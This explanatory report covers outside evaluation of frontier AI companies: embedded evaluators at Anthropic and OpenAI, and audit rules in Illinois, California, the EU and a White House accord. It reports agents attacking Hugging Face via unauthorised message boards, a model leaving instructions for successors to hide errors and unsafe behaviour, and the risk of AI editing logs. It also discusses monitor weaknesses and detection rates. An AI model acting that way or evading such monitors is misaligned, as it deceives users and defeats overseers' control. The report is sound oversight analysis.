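But one question the August investigation left out was whether the attack was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents. The day before METR agreed the scope with OpenAI, it had published a proposal for such investigations that recommended asking this question. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is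 unproven, and the August investigation can neither confirm nor refute it. Some of the outside assessments that OpenAI has agreed to since then will last much longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which six evaluators are to work inside the company for four months.

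## How much can evaluators inside AI companies examine?

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outsiders work inside their companies as embedded evaluators, meaning assessors with access to internal systems or staff. Amodei made his promise first, in an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Altman then pledged to follow him, and spoke of "employee-like access".

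According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. This access would let them assess how the company operates, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and identify its blind spots. This is close to a comprehensive review, and much broader than the tests of finished models that outsiders had mostly done before.

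By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced programmes. Anthropic gave one team wide access, while OpenAI gave each of four organisations a separate task. Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic said it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

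Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from evaluators. Without customer data, METR will find it hard to check how often people misuse Claude. Companies often involve lawyers after a serious incident, so some of the most informative documents may be privileged. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the work really requires them.

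Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. In return, METR's team has signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees.

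METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. Until then, a favourable report from SecureBio should carry less weight than one from METR, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

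These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. If METR concluded that Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors, some of its best evidence might be information of this kind. METR could object to a redaction, but readers would still have to take the conclusion partly on trust.

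### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Under a partnership Anthropic announced on 18 September, Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

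The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

Accenture's fee need not break the rule on payment, because Anthropic can pay the same amount whatever Accenture finds. The rule on other business is harder to meet, because Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments use AI and so has reasons to stay on good terms with leading developers and avoid alarming its clients. Accenture also plans to evaluate other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Having several customers would make it less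 dependent on any one of them, but a harsh report about the first could discourage others from hiring it.

METR does not have this problem, since it takes no payment for its assessments. On its *Updates* page, METR reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, although companies give it free use of their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nevertheless questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are common in a small field and do not show that METR's findings are biased. But they are a good reason to want more than one evaluator, and METR now has a leading role at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against leaving oversight to a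 handful of organisations.

The companies also choose who reviews them. In many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of a research team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Even an evaluator that funds its own work can therefore lose access by displeasing the company.

### Four tasks at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said the agreements were the first phase of a longer programme and supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. The four assessments mainly cover alignment and safeguards while models are being trained or used inside the company.

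Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's task. Its team will study "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions, by testing four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
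4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. In the first stage, OpenAI will give it selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (versions saved during training). Apollo will also see relevant training data, flagged behaviour, and records of how OpenAI intervened in the training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

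The rules on talking to employees are stricter. Apollo can suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI decides who is authorised. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

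METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. METR will be able to sample records of the model's attempts, monitoring reports and checkpoints, and will set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

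The other two tasks are smaller or less clearly defined. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI uses late in training, ITPro reported. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are meant primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps to fix a training run is not well placed to judge that run afterwards.

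### Scope, access and the right to publish

The dispute over "employee-like access" conflates three limits on an evaluator. Scope determines which questions the evaluator can ask, access determines what evidence they can use to answer them, and the right to publish determines what the public can learn.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, with three exclusions | No company veto; Anthropic can require redactions, which METR can criticise |
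| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Selected models, data and records; authorised staff | Own conclusions; OpenAI can ask for redactions; special rule for what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a separate test of monitors | Samples of checkpoints and records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
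| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Suppose an OpenAI manager ignored a researcher's warning about a dangerous model. One evaluator might never ask about it because the review did not cover managers' decisions. Another might ask but be unable to read the messages containing the warning. A third might hear about it in an interview but be unable to publish it. All three public reports could omit the warning and look identical unless the evaluators explained what had limited them.

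Limits on access and limits on publication need different remedies. OpenAI could let Apollo read every internal message without changing what Apollo may publish about them. If OpenAI dropped every restriction on publication, METR would still know little about the training runs it had not examined.

A real employee is also a poor model for an evaluator. Employees usually work on what their managers assign and sign agreements not to disclose what they learn, so an evaluator on exactly those terms could not tell the public about any findings. Altman's phrase therefore covers only access, and even that is open to interpretation. According to Mother Jones, METR proposes that evaluators should ideally be able to use the same code and computing systems as staff who investigate similar questions, including the code for training models. That access would be broad but not unlimited, since an employee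 studying alignment would not normally need payroll records.

By this standard, METR's team at Anthropic has roughly what Altman promised, and OpenAI's assessors do not. OpenAI may have good reasons for its narrower terms, but those reasons would justify a different promise from the one Altman made.

### The case for specific questions

OpenAI says that assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs". One argument for this is that each additional person with access to unreleased models and training code gives thieves another way to reach them, and a team studying one training run does not need the source code of everything else. Evaluators are targets too. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

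OpenAI has also argued, reasonably, that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim a test was designed to assess. Accountants do the same when they name the subject of an assurance report. If an evaluator spends four months looking around and reports no major concerns, readers learn very little about what would have counted as a concern. But if Apollo reports that training did reward subversion, readers will know which claim has failed.

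These claims matter because developers increasingly rely on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case might assume that monitors would notice a model plotting against its developers. An outsider who shows that this assumption is false undermines the whole argument, without having to examine the rest of the company. OpenAI says the outside assessments will complement its own.

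Small teams can do targeted reviews well. METR and Redwood Research staff found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, and a METR researcher took the same time to defeat Anthropic's monitors in the spring. Both exercises had a narrow question and a clear test of success, which was whether an attack got past the monitor.

Apollo's claims are harder to settle. The third claim is that models have *not* attempted subversion during internal use. One clear example would refute it, but no sample can prove it. If a fraction *r* of all records contains an attempt, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly chosen records is about

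e^(−*rn*)

If one record in 10,000 contained an attempt, Apollo would have a 5% chance of seeing none in 30,000 records. After a clean search of that size, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. But a company that runs its agents a million times could still have up to 100 attempts at that rate. If Apollo recognised only one attempt in five, the same clean search would be consistent with up to 500 attempts.

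Finding no subversion in tests or internal use therefore proves little unless the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which is Apollo's fourth claim. It would make sense for Apollo to test this claim early, for example by training a model to subvert its instructions and checking whether OpenAI's monitors detect the subversion.

Whether the claims hold also depends on what counts as subversion. UA.News reported that OpenAI has published evidence that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. This might already refute one of the claims under a broad definition, but might not under a narrow one that required a stable aim of escaping the developers' control. Apollo should settle the definition before looking at the evidence, because changing it afterwards will be tempting.

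### What a list of claims leaves out

METR starts from the worst that could plausibly happen and works back to the evidence that would rule it out. On alignment, its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks what a developer's internal incidents reveal and whether training might be hiding signs of something worse. On control, it asks whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. It also asks how much AI is speeding up the company's development of better AI.

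The argument for this approach is that an evaluator could confirm every claim on a list and still miss the real danger, because the developer's claims reflect risks it has already thought about. To find others, evaluators need to follow up on strange results, even when these lead to another model or team. METR's October proposal also called for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions.

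OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. It makes sense to start with the largest training run, since it may well produce the company's most capable model. But most of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. METR's assessment will not cover the next dangerous model if it comes from a smaller experiment.

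The four tasks also don't include measuring how much AI is accelerating OpenAI's research or judging how the company's managers respond to warnings. Apollo's work may provide some evidence about managers, because Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training. But OpenAI was so slow to recognise its own agents' attack in July that its response to incidents deserves a separate review.

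Evaluators who rely on records also need to know that the records are complete. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent can edit a log, sampling more logs will not reveal what it removed. The evaluator would have to examine how the company collects and stores its logs, which may not be on anyone's list of things to review.

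Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

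Korbak knows better than almost anyone outside the company what those investigators could see, though he may be bitter about losing his job. The history of the attack also supports him, since some of OpenAI's researchers already knew about the agents' unauthorised message boards.

An invented example shows how much the rules on talking to staff could matter. Suppose ten people in a company of 1,000 know about a serious problem. If evaluators can talk to 30 employees, and the company picks them without the problem in mind, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the ten is one of the 30. Suppose instead that any employee can approach the evaluators in private, and that each of the ten has a one-in-five chance of doing so. The evaluators then have an 89% chance of hearing about the problem. If the company has to know about the conversation first, each person's chance of coming forward might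 be only one in 50, and the evaluators' chance of hearing about the problem would fall to 18%.

A company acting in good faith would do better than random selection by authorising the people who know most about the agreed subject. OpenAI also says that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. These arrangements should work for problems that OpenAI knows about and is willing to discuss, but they are much less useful for problems its managers have not noticed or would prefer to keep quiet.

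One argument for keeping evaluators out of internal messages is that employees who know outsiders are reading may stop writing down their worries, which would hurt the company's own safety work. Messages also contain personal matters, and half-formed suspicions that could mislead an outsider. As a compromise, companies could let evaluators search only the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents, and let any employee contact the evaluators in confidence.

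The rule on confirming staff statements is easier to defend than the rule on who may speak. A single employee can be wrong, and Apollo would damage its reputation by publishing rumours. Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement, which gives OpenAI some reason to answer honestly. METR's spring pilot gave readers less protection, since a company could withdraw without METR telling anyone.

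### Can six people cover a company?

Even with better terms, there may be too few evaluators. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said of Anthropic's programme that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that evaluators with employee-level access also face the same volume of documents as employees, and would spend most of their capacity just keeping up, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

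Six full-time people are a large team by the standards of some other industries. If METR's team worked at Anthropic for a year, it would put in about 10,500 hours, around five times what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recently spent on baseline inspections at a typical two-reactor site. Even Apollo's four months at OpenAI come to about 4,000 hours, or 500 person-days, while the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had at most 18.

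But the nuclear inspectors have advantages over the AI evaluators. A reactor changes slowly, and inspectors arrive with written procedures, legal requirements and decades of results from similar plants. Evaluators at an AI company have to invent many of their methods while the models and the software around them change from month to month. They may spend much of their 4,000 hours working out what to measure.

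Evaluators also cannot read everything. If each member of Apollo's team read 20 records of agents' work a day and did nothing else for four months, the team would finish about 10,000. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a single hacking test in July. Random sampling helps evaluators find common behaviour, but a rare and dangerous event may appear in only a few records, so they will need AI agents to search for it. Checking those agents' output also takes human time. After the August investigation, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that such output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

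Six people may be enough for Apollo, because it has only four claims to test and OpenAI will provide tools and computing power. Krell's objection is stronger at Anthropic, where METR's team has a much wider range of subjects to cover. The team will have to leave most of the company unexamined, so its choice of what to study will determine the review's scope in practice. The advantage is that METR can choose after seeing the evidence and change its choice when something looks wrong.

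### Reading the first reports

By late November these programmes were only weeks old, and Apollo had not said when its pilot would begin. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report: misalignment on 20 October and automated research on 5 November. As with earlier risk reports, it presented both as external reviews of what Anthropic had written. These reviews are useful checks on the company's reasoning, but they do not show what six people with broad access can find on their own.

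When METR does report on both companies, readers will want to compare them, which would be unfair to Anthropic if the terms stay as they are. Suppose each company has 20 serious weaknesses, and METR can examine areas containing 15 of them at Anthropic and five at OpenAI. If it finds 60% of the weaknesses in those areas, it will report nine at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, although the two companies are equally safe. A company that expected the public to make this comparison would have a reason to limit what its evaluators could examine.

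METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work at Anthropic, and Apollo has promised to list the questions at OpenAI that it could not assess. Readers should look at those passages before they count the findings. It would help if the evaluators also recorded each request a company refused and the reason it gave. Refusing to share customer data is easy to justify, much more so than refusing to let a willing employee speak in private.

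## What must an AI auditor cover under laws and proposed standards?

Embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, but a law can make reviews mandatory. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to do so for developers of the most capable AI models, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York do not require this. Six American companies have promised outside assessments in a voluntary agreement with the White House. Under most of these arrangements, auditors will judge a company largely by rules it wrote itself.

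### What auditors in Illinois will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using models internally.

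The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. Because that section requires the company to follow its own framework, the auditor has to look at what staff do as well as what they have written. The section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence. The required audit does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Yet Illinois will let a company follow a federal regime instead only if that regime includes audits of incident reporting.

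The Act further limits the audit by defining catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A framework can therefore leave out harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents and, apparently, a cyberattack that a human criminal directs with a model's help.

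The July attack on Hugging Face probably fell well short of these thresholds. But the framework must deal with the risk that models will get around oversight during internal use, so an auditor would still have had good reason to ask how OpenAI monitored the agents in its tests.

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It can require auditors to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a company could refuse on the grounds that the Act requires it to provide only materials.

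The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them. The Act does not specify how much assurance the auditor must provide, so two auditors could both find "substantial" compliance after doing very different amounts of work.

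A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to be covered. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation, but having a weak framework is not, as long as it deals with all ten subjects, so a company that promises less runs less risk of its auditor finding a violation.

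### Laws without audits, and audits without laws

The Illinois law borrows many of its duties from California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Those two laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they don't require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois' audit requirement as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

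California instead enacted two laws in September 2026 that set conditions for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because if someone later sues over harm, a court can consider an audit that meets the state's standards, though the audit does not settle the case.

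The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work. Their reports must state the scope of the audit, any matters within it that they did not assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. These disclosures would help readers interpret a clean report, but the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor also does not have to list important subjects outside the scope.

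The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to let qualified outsiders test these models for severe risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. They also agree to review whether their safety framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, but they can do this review themselves.

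President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have its own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and a board committee that hears from both the team and the assessor. The assessor examines "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

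| Text | What the outsider examines | Yardstick | How often | Access | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, disclosures and internal controls | The Act and the company's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary, under security rules | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None for auditors | Not applicable | Not applicable | The company's own framework and reports |
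| California SB 813 | Whatever the company asks for | The auditor's methods, which the state reviews | No set interval | By agreement | State criteria for auditors; audit reports need not be published |
| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | State law and available industry standards | No set interval | Not specified, but auditors must report gaps to the company | Auditors' registration details |
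| EU code of practice | Severe risks from a model | Risk levels the company has set | For new models, with exceptions | Enough to test the model | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| White House Accord | Controls, monitoring and detection | Whether they work "as intended" | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing specified; reports go to the board |

### A framework that everyone follows

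A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised. An adequacy audit checks whether keeping those promises would be enough to control the risk. An outcome test is meant to show what actually happens, for example by attacking a safeguard to see if it holds. A seemingly comprehensive compliance audit, covering a framework's thresholds, safeguards, security and governance, can find perfect compliance without revealing that the framework is too weak in one of these areas.

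A hypothetical company promises in its framework that an automatic monitor will read a random 1% of its internal AI agent sessions and that staff will investigate every alarm within a day. The company says the monitor detects 80% of the sabotage attempts it reads. Over a year, agents attempt sabotage in 20 sessions.

An auditor checking compliance would look at the records, confirm that the monitor read 1% of sessions and that staff answered every alarm on time, and report full compliance. An auditor checking adequacy would multiply the two percentages and see that the company has only a 0.8% chance of catching any one attempt. Its chance of catching at least one of the 20 is

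1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)²⁰ ≈ 15%

So the company could follow its framework perfectly and still have an 85% chance of missing every attempt. Similarly, staff at the Army's anthrax laboratory at Dugway seem to have followed protocols that did not reliably kill the spores.

The adequacy auditor has accepted the 80% figure without testing it. An auditor testing outcomes could imitate sabotage in 100 sessions, make sure the monitor reads all of them, and count the alarms. If the monitor raised only 50, the company's chance of catching at least one real attempt would fall to about 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the monitor would need to read about 28% of sessions instead of 1%. This test is also limited, because real sabotage may not look like the imitations.

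The Accord's phrase "as intended" is ambiguous here. If the company intends the monitor to catch sabotage, an assessor should test whether it does, but if the company intends it only to read 1% of sessions, the monitor can work as intended without catching any sabotage.

In Illinois, a bold auditor might use the requirement for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls to criticise the 1% rule. But the Act calls for recommendations only on how the company can improve its compliance, and a company that dislikes the criticism can hire a different auditor the next year. If it approaches three firms, and each independently has a 40% chance of accepting the rule without comment, the chance that at least one will do so is 78%.

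Legislators have some good reasons to require auditors to check only compliance. They cannot easily write a safe monitoring rate into law when the technology changes every few months. Auditors are also more likely to agree on whether a company broke a rule than on whether the rule was good enough, which matters if the company might be fined. And companies often break their own rules, as OSHA found at refineries.

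A law can give auditors a standard that the company did not write. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm, and would have required annual audits of compliance with its provisions. Auditors would presumably have had to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, regardless of the company's own policy. This would have been hard, and different auditors might have reached different answers.

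According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created two sets of standards, one for meeting the state's legal requirements and another for systems that substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. The final law does not include the second set.

### Broad grades from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index whose strengths and weaknesses are almost the opposite of an Illinois audit's. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies using 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. No company received better than a C+.

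The experts can judge a company by standards other than its own. They can give its framework a poor grade for setting thresholds too high, even if the company follows it faithfully. They also compare companies on the same questions, while METR tried to avoid such comparisons in its spring pilot.

The index is a good way to spot missing commitments but a much weaker guide to how safely a company works, because it relies mostly on what companies have published or said in reply to a questionnaire. A panel reading public documents in June 2026, for example, could not have learned about the agents' unauthorised message boards at OpenAI. A company can also improve its grade by publishing a better policy before anyone has checked whether staff follow it.

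### Four levels of outside audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use private evidence to verify a company's claims about safety and security, then evaluate its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. Using best practices as a standard would let an auditor criticise a company's framework even if the company had followed it. This would not help much if the whole industry were careless. For example, if every developer's monitors read 1% of sessions, an auditor who considered only best practices would find nothing to criticise.

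Their scope is much wider than the Illinois Act's, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation because risks come from the interaction of software, hardware and how a company makes decisions, and can arise from a model the company never releases. The attack on Hugging Face, six months after they published, came mostly from such a model.

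They accept that an individual audit can concentrate on one area, as long as audits as a whole cover every area. This is sensible if somebody checks for gaps between the audits. That checking was weak when the US Department of Energy divided safety reviews between its offices.

Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, because readers need to know how much confidence a conclusion deserves and because the right depth depends on the danger:

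- AAL-1 corresponds to the best outside assessments available in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all leading AI developers.
- AAL-2 adds more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
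- AAL-3 takes less for granted and covers more of the company's systems, processes and risks, but auditors do not yet have the techniques or the organisation to achieve it.
- AAL-4 is also out of reach for now. At this level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's programme at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, since METR's staff can see internal systems and talk to employees. The Illinois Act does not mention these levels, and an auditor might satisfy it well below AAL-2 by reading documents on the company's premises and never testing a model.

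AAL-4 sounds stronger than any assurance accountants offer, because they accept that even "reasonable assurance" leaves some risk of a wrong conclusion. It may be worth researching in case governments someday need to verify each other's promises about AI, but ordinary company audits are unlikely to provide it soon.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire, because AI systems change so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should state what each finding depends on and withdraw it when that changes. They would periodically examine subjects that change slowly, such as safety culture, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automatic checks for things that change daily. Under the Illinois Act, by contrast, a company could publish an audit in March, release a much more capable model in April, and have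 no duty to get another audit until the following year.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies helped write the paper. They know the practical problems well, but they could also benefit from greater demand for audits. The paper notes that being listed as an author does not mean agreeing with every claim in it.

### Cost, auditors, secrets and standards

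An audit of a whole company would cost $1.8 million if it took six people a year and each cost $300,000. That is more than the highest fine in Illinois for a first failure to have an audit. Governments would have costs too. A California agency estimated that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

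Brundage and colleagues reply that customers and insurers could make audits worth the expense, and that auditors could automate some of their work. Governments could require audits before buying AI systems, with stricter rules for health and defence, and could settle which AI risks insurers will cover. These incentives would matter more to a company that sells to governments than to one that mainly serves consumers. But for the largest developers, a few million dollars is little to spend on checking a technology they describe as dangerous.

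The shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome. If ten AI companies each needed an audit team of six, auditing organisations would have to find 60 people who understood both advanced AI and auditing, while paying less than AI companies do. Independence rules make the pool smaller. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from assigning people to subjects for which they had material responsibility at the same company in the previous 12 months, which excludes some of the people who know those subjects best. Brundage and colleagues support similar waiting periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. They also propose accrediting auditors, with separate qualifications for different specialties, and letting several organisations work together when none has all the skills. Accreditation would help customers choose between auditors, but it could take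 years to increase the number of auditors.

Companies also worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues point out that they already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. A company's board could receive the full report and the public a redacted version. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. This idea looks less attractive after the errors AI agents made in the Hugging Face investigation, where people could at least check the original records.

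The most serious objection is that standards are immature, because the meaning of an audit depends on the standards used. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which help them decide how to gather evidence but do not set an acceptable level of risk from a biological weapon. AB 1405 requires auditors to use recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows for the possibility that they are not.

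Brundage and colleagues accept that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to widen the scope if they find something worrying. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw accreditation, and government would have the final say on its standards. Until such standards exist, letting auditors choose their own criteria will make audits harder to compare. That is still better than letting the companies choose, as the Accord largely does by having its signatories meet to set standards. California's SB 813 is more balanced, because the working groups that help identify its standards must include AI safety experts as well as engineers from competing companies.

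Illinois has a way to improve its audit standard over time. From January 2029, its emergency management agency must report every year on the safety of these models and recommend any changes to the Act. If auditors at several companies criticised the same weak control, the agency could recommend a minimum requirement for it. But the Act entitles the agency only to the redacted reports, so it might not see the details it needs to write one.
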